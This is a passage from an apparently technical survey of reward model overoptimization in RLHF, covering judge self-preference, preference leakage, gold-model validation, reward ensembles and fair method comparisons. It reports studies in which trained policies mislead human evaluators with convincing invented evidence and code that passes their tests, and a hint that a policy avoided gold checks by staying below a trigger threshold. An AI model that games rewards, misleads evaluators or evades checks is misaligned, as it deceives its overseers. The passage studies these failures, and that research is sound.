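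Comparing different judges on the same responses separates favoritism from response quality. The Yi judge gave Yi responses a win rate of 49.7%, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, so the Yi judge favored its own family by 7.6 percentage points. By this measure, all four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Checking only whether a judge prefers its own family to the others can miss this bias, because it confuses favoritism with quality. The Yi judge looked unbiased on that check because it gave the other families an average win rate of 50.1%, close to the 49.7% it gave Yi.

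Familiar wording seems to explain much of the bonus. On average, judges assigned tokens in related responses about twice the probability of tokens in unrelated ones. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of a shared family by 61%. Favoritism also varies by judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. Wang and colleagues found only a small effect in their gold models. The Qwen-based model scored Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based model did, and the Llama-based model showed no preference for Llama responses.

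If the bonus is constant, it cancels when researchers measure how much a policy improved over its own reference policy, but not if training makes the policy write more like the gold model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 write training responses, fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set, and asked the three large models to judge the results.

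The preference leakage score measures this bias by comparing two judges' win rates for the same trained model. If the related judge gives the model a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the related judge's win rate is 20% higher than that average. The score is the average of this percentage over both trained models. The table shows the scores for Mistral 7B models that learned from GPT-4o or Gemini. The last column converts each score into the win rate a related judge would give if the two models were equally good.

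| Relation between the source of training data and the judge | Training method | Leakage score | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Imitating responses | 23.6% | 62% |
| Same family and series | Imitating responses | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | Imitating responses | 2.8% | 51% |
| Same model | DPO on preference labels | 5.2% | 53% |

The bias was much weaker between distantly related models. It also varied by pairing, and for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the score was close to zero even when the same model wrote the data and judged the result. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, rewriting responses to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pairing from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of what the trained models had learned was therefore style that their related judges rated highly.

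The DPO result is the most relevant to tests with proxy and gold models, because the large model supplied only preference labels and then judged the policy, so it acted as both proxy and gold model, the closest relation the two can have. The bias was much smaller than when the policy imitated the judge's responses, but even a bias of a few points can be as large as the difference between two alignment methods.

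## How can the gold model itself be checked?

A test with a gold model measures progress towards whatever that model rewards. The gold model is a trained network that makes errors, and optimization produces unusual responses that it may not have been trained to score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't detect such errors. They also warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so testing one against another may not predict what happens when people judge the responses.

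A gold model can miss a problem, as it did with one of the policies that Raychev and colleagues trained. At the point where the gold judge rated this policy highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition, which would be obvious to anyone who read ten.

### Agreement with human labels

The simplest check is to measure how often the gold model agrees with human labels on comparisons it wasn't trained on. The gold judge in the story-writing study was trained on 21,000 pairs of stories posted on Reddit, and it agreed with the labels on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The story with more votes was labelled as the preferred one, so nobody had necessarily compared the two stories directly. Some of the 21% disagreement may therefore come from the votes rather than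 the judge.

A bigger problem is that people wrote all of these stories. The judge then had to score stories by language models that had been through hundreds of training steps. The 79% is therefore weak evidence of how well it scored them.

Measurements on ordinary responses can be a poor guide to optimized ones. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the proxy and gold scores of the reference policies' responses changed with length at almost the same rate. During RL, these rates diverged. With the Llama policy and Llama proxy, a 2.7-fold increase in response length was associated with a proxy score 0.14 standard deviations higher and a gold score 0.07 standard deviations lower. A gold model's scores could similarly diverge from the judgments of the people it stands in for.

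Raychev and colleagues' gold judge started as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it may revert to that model's preferences on unfamiliar text. They suggest testing this by having both models judge human stories, stories the policy wrote early in training, and stories it wrote late in training. If the two models agree more on the late stories, the gold judge's training on human preferences is probably having less effect there. The team hasn't run this test, and it wouldn't show whether people would like the late stories less.

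### A second gold model or an outside judge

Another model can check the gold model by scoring the optimized responses themselves, which takes little compute. The two gold models that Wang and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.925 on the reference policies' responses and preferred the same response in 91.4% of pairs. Both models were trained on the same comparisons, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems.

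The team therefore added judges from other families. Two Gemma 4 judges agreed with the average gold score on 85.4% and 86.4% of 444 response pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0% of the pairs where it reached a clear verdict. In about a quarter of all pairs it reached none, because it chose the same position after the two responses were swapped. Counting those pairs as half agreement lowers its figure to about 79%.

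None of these figures is the gold model's accuracy. Suppose a gold model and a judge agree on 85% of pairs. If they make errors equally often and independently, each is right about 92% of the time. But if both are wrong on 10% of pairs, and each is wrong on half of the 15% where they disagree, each is right only 82.5% of the time.

Agreement also depends on how close the responses are in quality. The two Gemma judges agreed on 89% of 294 pairs. They agreed on 98% of the 211 pairs where both were confident, but on only about 66% of the other 83. Two similar alignment methods will produce many close pairs, so an agreement rate measured on a varied set probably overstates how often the judges would agree when comparing those methods.

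Outside judges can still reveal differences that the gold score misses. Wang and colleagues tried several versions of their gold checks, in which the gold score occasionally replaces the proxy score during training. In the targeted version, a check occurred when the main proxy scored a response much higher than a proxy from another family did. The judges compared each final policy with the reference policy.

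| Training | Average gold score | Win rate according to the Gemma judges |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 1.67 | 66.6% |
| Random checks on 20% of responses | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| Targeted checks on about 8% of responses | 1.67 | 73.1% |
| Gold score for every response | 2.24 | 75.7% |

Training with targeted checks gave the same average gold score as training on the proxy alone, but a win rate 6.5 points higher. Training on the gold score throughout raised the gold score by 0.57 standard deviations, but raised the win rate by only 2.6 points more than targeted checks did. Part of the discrepancy may arise because a few large gains can raise an average score without affecting many comparisons. The judges' verdicts may also reflect something that the gold scores don't. The team had decided in advance to rely mainly on the judges for these runs, because a gold model used in training is no longer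 a neutral evaluator.

Raychev and colleagues used a second judge to check their main finding, that judges that answer immediately train better policies than judges that reason first. The second judge was a much larger Qwen3 model, from the same family as the gold judge. It preferred stories from the policies trained with immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 63%). The count was 17 of 40 for policies trained with 4B judges and 25 of 40 for those trained with 14B judges.

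These are too few comparisons to tell which kind of judge is better. But the gold judge's Elo ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% for the same two settings, well above the 42.5% and 62.5% from the second judge. The gold judge may have exaggerated the advantage. Some of the difference could also come from the choice of policies, because the team picked the version of each policy with the highest gold rating, and a high rating is partly luck.

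### Questions with exact answers

In mathematics, researchers can compare a gold model with the correct answers. Kim and colleagues used a Skywork model that scores each step of a solution as gold, because it gave the highest accuracy under best-of-64. The table gives γ, their measure of overoptimization, under both standards for some of the 13 other reward models, with a policy specialized in mathematics:

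| Reward model | γ against the gold model | γ against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The gold model itself | 0 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| ArmoRM | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| OASST 1.4B | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gold model ranked the 13 proxies in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two columns. But it understated the amount of overoptimization, by 0.07 on average and by 0.15 for the best proxy. That proxy and the gold model both build on Qwen2.5, so shared errors may be part of the reason. Any gold model has a perfect γ of 0 when measured against itself, but judged by correct answers, this one was only slightly better than the best proxy.

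The results for the other policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, shouldn't count as independent evidence, even though the correlation is even higher, at 0.99. For 12 of the 13 proxies, γ against correct answers is 1.76 times γ against the gold model, and two separate measurements would hardly ever give such a constant ratio.

A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a gold model that is reliable on mathematics may be unreliable on advice or essays. For open-ended responses, researchers can write questions that test one known fact, as Wang and colleagues did by asking about nonexistent studies and laws. On the reference policies' responses, the gold models scored invented details 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below admissions of uncertainty. On responses from a Qwen policy after RL with a Llama proxy, they still scored invented details lower, but by only 0.26 to 0.67 standard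 deviations.

### Rankings of whole methods

A gold model that misjudges many pairs could still rank alignment methods correctly, because random errors average out over a large test. Dubois and colleagues based the 2023 AlpacaFarm project on this idea. They compared results from simulated annotators with results from human feedback and found that the simulation reproduced the correlations between methods' results.

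A high correlation between rankings helps separate good methods from bad ones, but it can hide a mistake about which method is best. With ten methods, swapping first and second place lowers Spearman's correlation only from 1 to 0.988. The noise-free version of AlpacaFarm made this mistake with best-of-1024 and PPO. A past ranking also can't guarantee that the gold model will rank a new method correctly, since the new method may produce a kind of error that none of the earlier ones did.

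### Human ratings of optimized responses

The most direct check is to ask people to judge the optimized responses, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. For their training labels, they mixed summaries from the current policy with summaries from the initial policy, human-written references and other baselines. A check on a gold model can use a similar mixture. If people and the gold model agree on 85% of pairs from early in training but only 70% of pairs from the end, the gold model is becoming less reliable as the policy changes.

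But people make mistakes too, and optimization can make their mistakes more frequent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers whose correctness was already known. For a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each policy wrote answers before and after PPO, and the evaluators didn't know which were which.

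| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | Wrong answers accepted after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained policies defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the program written before training.

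The programming reward gave credit for passing the two easiest tests. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while true correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. Choosing a gold model by its agreement with these evaluators would therefore favor the two-test reward over a perfect judge of programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiment. The code cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being true. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated one of the two reading settings with a newer policy and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluation.

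*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argued that many companies also have to shorten their inputs, and that withholding the passage simulates supervisors who have no time to check long documents.

The critics are right that the reading experiment doesn't show what ordinary RLHF does, because the policy had little chance of learning to be correct. The experiment is still relevant to checking a gold model, because the evaluators did have the passage and accepted many more wrong answers once training made the arguments more persuasive. The programming experiment had milder problems. About a third of its prompts were cut short, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect.

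Human ratings are most useful when the raters have enough time and information to find errors. If some of the questions have known answers, researchers can measure whether the raters accept more wrong answers as optimization proceeds.

### How much does 85% agreement limit a comparison?

Suppose people would prefer method A's response to method B's in a share w of comparisons. The gold model sometimes disagrees with them, and its measured win rate for A is:

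measured win rate = w + (share of errors favoring A) − (share of errors favoring B)

Both shares are fractions of all comparisons, so with 85% agreement they add up to 15%. The table shows how much the split between them matters.

| True win rate of A | Errors favoring A | Errors favoring B | Measured win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 9% | 6% | 53% |
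| 48% | 9% | 6% | 51% |
| 50% | 15% | 0% | 65% |

In the first two rows, the gold model is equally likely to be wrong whichever response is better. Such random errors pull the measured win rate towards 50%, leaving 70% of the true lead, but they can't reverse the winner. More data can overcome them. If the true win rate is 54%, the measured rate would be expected to be two standard errors above 50% after 625 comparisons with perfect labels, or about 1,280 with this gold model.

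Errors that favor one method are much more harmful. If 60% of the errors favor A, its measured win rate rises by 3 points, which is enough to make it look better than B when it is slightly worse. More comparisons would make the wrong result look more certain. In the worst case, all the errors favor the same method and shift the result by 15 points. An agreement rate of 85% therefore isn't enough to establish the winner when the measured win rate is between 35% and 65%. With the 79% agreement in the story-writing study, that range would be 29% to 71%.

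The gold model's errors are likely to favor one method when the methods differ in something that the gold model misjudges. For example, if one method produces longer answers and the gold model overrates length, most of the errors will favor that method. Researchers should therefore report how many errors favor each method as well as the total.

People can judge a random sample of the same comparisons to estimate the gold model's bias. If they agree with the gold model on 85% of n comparisons, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about √(0.15/n). For n = 667, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a 3-point bias would be just detectable. At the rate Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers, 667 judgments would cost about $200, although careful raters would cost more.

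Researchers can then subtract the estimated bias from the gold model's win rate. If the gold model has scored enough comparisons to make its own sampling error negligible, the corrected win rate also has a standard error of 1.5 points. Reaching the same precision with human ratings alone would take about 1,110 comparisons, so a gold model with 85% agreement reduces the number of human comparisons by only 40%. With 95% agreement, about 220 human comparisons would be enough.

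## Can the choice of proxy and gold model change which method wins?

Yes, and reward model ensembles are the clearest example. An ensemble scores each response with several proxies and combines the scores, so that one proxy's mistake matters less. Two of four studies that compared an ensemble with a single proxy found that the ensemble produced better responses, and the other two found the opposite. The studies used different proxies, gold models and tuning, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

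### How an ensemble is meant to help

Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores of five proxies. The simplest takes the average, and worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = average − λ × variance

Suppose four proxies give response A a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give response B 1.8. A has the higher average, 2.0 to 1.8, but B has the higher minimum, 1.8 to 1. B also ranks higher under the disagreement penalty with λ at 0.5, because A's scores have a variance of 4, which lowers its combined score to 0.

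If all five proxies gave A a 6, every rule would choose A. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on how much of their error the proxies share. In the simple normal model, with a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 1.5 for each proxy, best-of-100 with one proxy gains 1.59 gold standard deviations. Averaging five proxies with independent errors raises this to 2.20. If two-thirds of the error variance is common to all the proxies, averaging five gives only 1.73, and adding more can't raise the gain above 1.77. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, its policy converges to the one that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

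### Gold labels and human labels

Coste and colleagues trained all five proxies on the same gold-labelled data, varying only the random seed, which changed the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. With 44M proxies and 25% of labels flipped, the gold score under best-of-n did not decline up to n = 12,500 with the two cautious rules, but it did with the plain average. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

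Despite the 75% improvement in gold score under best-of-n, responses chosen with the disagreement penalty beat those chosen with a single proxy in only 58% of comparisons. The advantage also varied with proxy size. With 1.3B proxies, the penalty won 74% of best-of-n comparisons. With 7M proxies under PPO, it won 59%, while the plain average won 51%, hardly better than a single proxy.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained their proxies on human preferences for summaries and chatbot responses. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The gold model was a larger T5 trained on the same preferences.

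These are the gold scores for summaries after RL, with each ensemble averaging five proxies:

| Proxy size | KL penalty | Single proxy | Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220M | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
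| 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With 220M proxies, weakening the penalty lowered the gold score even for the more diverse ensemble, so ensembling reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Varying the pretraining seed helped clearly more than varying the fine-tuning seed with 770M proxies. With 3B proxies, the advantage was not clear when ensembles averaged their scores, though with medians the pretraining ensemble still led by 0.23 at the weaker penalty. Under best-of-64, the order was consistent. With 3B proxies, the win rate over the reference policy was 85.3% for a single proxy, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% for the pretraining ensemble.

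The ensemble members still shared some errors. About 8% of the chatbot responses in the preference data contained lists, compared with roughly half of the responses after RL against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Every member scored these changes as improvements, so no way of combining their scores could have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but not for responses far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

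Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization under RL when they evaluated policies with a prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not been trained on the preference data, than with the T5 gold model. They conclude that a gold model trained on the same preferences as the proxies can overestimate the quality of the resulting policy.

Their seeds also provide a fairly direct test of whether a shared base model hides proxy error. With 3B proxies, best-of-64 raised the proxy's own score for summaries by 2.21 points. Scores rose by 1.96 points under other reward models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 under those from different runs. All of these models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Measured with a gold model from the proxy's own pretraining run, the proxy-gold gap would therefore have been only about half as large as with one from another run.

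The stronger result from Coste and colleagues therefore seems to come from the test as much as from the method. Their ensembles varied only the fine-tuning seed, which was usually the less effective choice in the later study. But their gold model supplied the labels, so the test counted any systematic bias in those labels as quality. The flipped labels also mattered, because without them Coste and colleagues found it difficult to observe overoptimization under best-of-n, which left little decline for an ensemble to prevent.

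### When a single proxy does better

Wang and colleagues tried an ensemble of two proxies from different model families, which should have made it more diverse. The policy's reward was the lower of the two scores. In the Gemma judges' comparisons, this policy beat the reference policy 61.4% of the time, while a policy trained on the Qwen proxy alone beat it 66.6% of the time. This result comes from two training runs and 300 prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

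One likely reason is that gold scores under the single proxy had only levelled off, so there was little decline to prevent. Another is that taking the lower score protects against a proxy that overrates bad responses, but not against one that underrates good ones. For example, if two proxies give a direct answer 2.0 and 0.1 and an evasive answer 0.5 and 0.6, the rule prefers the evasive answer, even though the direct one has the higher average (1.05 versus 0.55).

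The Llama proxy may have had this effect. It was the only proxy from another family that the team used for RL, and policies trained on it alone mostly stopped answering factual questions. The ensemble's responses averaged 728 tokens, closer to the average for the Qwen policy trained on the Llama proxy (847) than for the one trained on the Qwen proxy (420). An ensemble with more members might have reduced the problem if it averaged their scores, but not if it took the lowest score.

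The scores also have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If one proxy's scores for a prompt are all shifted down by 3 points, that proxy will usually supply the lowest score, and the ensemble will behave like that proxy alone. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Wang and colleagues standardized each proxy's scores over all prompts together, which doesn't remove differences on individual prompts.

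Ensembles also did worse than a single proxy in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026). The highest gold gain during training was 0.94 with an average of five proxies and 1.00 with the disagreement penalty. A single proxy reached 1.20 with PPO and 1.27 with GRPO.

However, the single proxy was a separate 184M-parameter model, not one of the five in the ensemble. OpenAssistant had already trained it as a reward model, and the team fine-tuned it further on 20,000 gold-labelled comparisons. The five were smaller general-purpose language models that the team trained on gold-labelled comparisons for one epoch. The ensemble may therefore have lost because its members were weaker. Both Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each ensemble with its average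 member.

That comparison has its own weakness, because five proxies take more compute than one. In the best-of-64 test on summaries, an ensemble of five 770M proxies from different pretraining runs had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 85.3% for a single 3B proxy. In the best-of-32 test on chatbot responses, the same ensemble had 79.2% and the single proxy had 77.9%. The ensemble's advantage was therefore small or absent when the total sizes were roughly equal. An ensemble may still be cheaper for a developer who already has a small pretrained model and only needs to fine-tune copies of it.

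### The same method with three proxies

Wang, Liu and Blanchet ran their experiments mainly to test a new training method under different proxies. The method assumes that the proxy's scores for the possible responses to a prompt may be wrong by a total of δ points. An older approach, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), chooses the policy with the highest reward in the worst case. The new method, DRRO, instead minimizes regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy one could have chosen knowing the errors.

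If π_i is the probability of response i and r_i is its proxy score, the two methods maximize:

DRO: Σ π_i r_i − δ × (largest π_i)

DRRO: Σ π_i r_i − (largest value of r_i − δπ_i)

Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 2. DRO gives each response a probability of one third regardless of the proxy's ranking, while DRRO gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The practical version of DRRO adds a bonus to the proxy scores used in GRPO. The bonus is larger for responses that score highly but have a low probability under the current policy, and δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

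Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that DRRO earns at least as much gold reward as DRO if the gold model ranks the responses exactly as the proxy does. But neither method is needed in that case, because always choosing the proxy's top response is better than using either.

The main experiment used a 0.5B policy and the fine-tuned 184M proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. DRRO reached a peak gold gain of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.79 for DRO. The team then repeated the test with two other proxies, the same 184M model before fine-tuning (73.6% agreement) and a 435M OpenAssistant model (95.2%).

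With the weakest proxy, overoptimization was most visible and the methods' gold scores differed most. With the strongest proxy, the methods performed similarly and DRRO had little advantage. The team considers DRRO's improvement clearest at 85.7%, where the proxy was informative but still made enough mistakes for a correction to matter.

The normal model gives a sense of how much room each proxy leaves for improvement:

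| Pairwise agreement | Implied correlation | Best-of-n gold gain lost to proxy error |
|---|---|---|
| 73.6% | 0.68 | 32% |
| 85.7% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 95.2% | 0.99 | 1% |

At 95.2% agreement, even a perfect correction could hardly raise the gold score. A researcher would conclude that DRRO was useless after testing only that pair, but would recommend it after testing only the middle pair. The proxies also differed in size and training, so agreement may not be the only cause of the change.

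High agreement doesn't prove that a proxy is good, either. The strongest proxy agrees with the gold model 95.2% of the time, but both are built on DeBERTa-v3-large, so some of that agreement may come from shared errors. If it does, the methods may have differed in ways that this gold model couldn't detect. This proxy also appears to be the OASST model that Jinnai and colleagues paired with Eurus, where the correlation implied only about 64% agreement. The two figures come from different prompts and responses, but they suggest that the same proxy can look nearly perfect under one gold model and mediocre under another.

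### Tuning and stopping with gold scores

A method's advantage can also come from information a developer wouldn't have. Wang, Liu and Blanchet set the initial value of δ by comparing proxy and gold scores on a small sample of responses, then tuned the remaining settings with the gold model. They tried more than 30 combinations of settings for DRRO, but appear to have run most of the competing methods at a single setting. Tuning regularized best-of-n and choosing n with HedgeTune also use gold scores.

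Such a search favors the new method partly through luck. If 35 settings were equally good and their measured gold gains varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, we would expect the best to look about 0.1 better than average. DRRO's lead over GRPO was 0.16. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the advantage due to lucky runs, but not the benefit of having tuned against the gold model.

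Coste and colleagues also used gold scores to choose settings, but they treated the methods more evenly. In their main PPO comparison, every method used the KL penalty that gave it the best final gold score. They showed that the cautious ensembles matched or beat the average single proxy at every penalty they tried, and that many values of λ worked. These results are more useful to a developer than the best score, because they mean a rough guess at the settings would probably have been good enough.

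The stopping point matters as much as the settings. Reporting each method's peak gold score, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet do, hides the harm from training too long. Comparing methods only at the end of a long run makes a single proxy that peaked early look worse than it would with sensible stopping.

This effect was large for the 220M proxies in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues. At the weakest KL penalty, the pretraining ensemble led the single proxy by 0.97 points. When each used the penalty that gave it the best gold score, the lead was only 0.05. The ensemble mainly helps people who can't tell when to stop optimizing, as is usual in practice, but a test that reports only the best scores would miss this benefit.

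### Gold scores in training

Some methods use gold scores during training. Wang and colleagues tested gold checks of this kind, and whether they helped depends heavily on the measure. Targeted checks left the final gold score unchanged but raised the judges' win rate. They also cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.05, because the proxy score rose much less than it did without checks.

A policy trained with gold scores can also learn to exploit the gold model or the rule for using it. When crossing a threshold triggered a targeted check, Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more responses just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would predict. Under random checks, the excess was 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, which includes zero, so the result is only a first hint that the policy was avoiding checks.

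### What a fair comparison keeps equal

Every method should get the same tuning budget. If a new method gets 35 settings, the baseline should get 35 combinations of KL penalty, learning rate and stopping point. An ensemble also needs two baselines: the average performance of its members, and a single larger proxy that takes about as much compute as the ensemble.

Researchers should choose each method's settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, so that no method wins just because its settings happen to suit the test prompts. A method can still be tuned to the gold model's preferences, so the final scores should come from an evaluator that played no part in labelling, tuning or training, like the Gemma judges in the tests of gold checks.

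Methods that use gold scores in training should be compared with other ways of using the same number of scores. The targeted checks covered about 8% of the 307,200 responses in each run, or roughly 25,000 responses. That many scores would have been enough to label at least 12,000 more comparisons for the proxy, which had learned from only about 3,000. Qwen proxies trained on larger datasets were clearly more accurate, so training a better proxy might have helped as much as the checks did.
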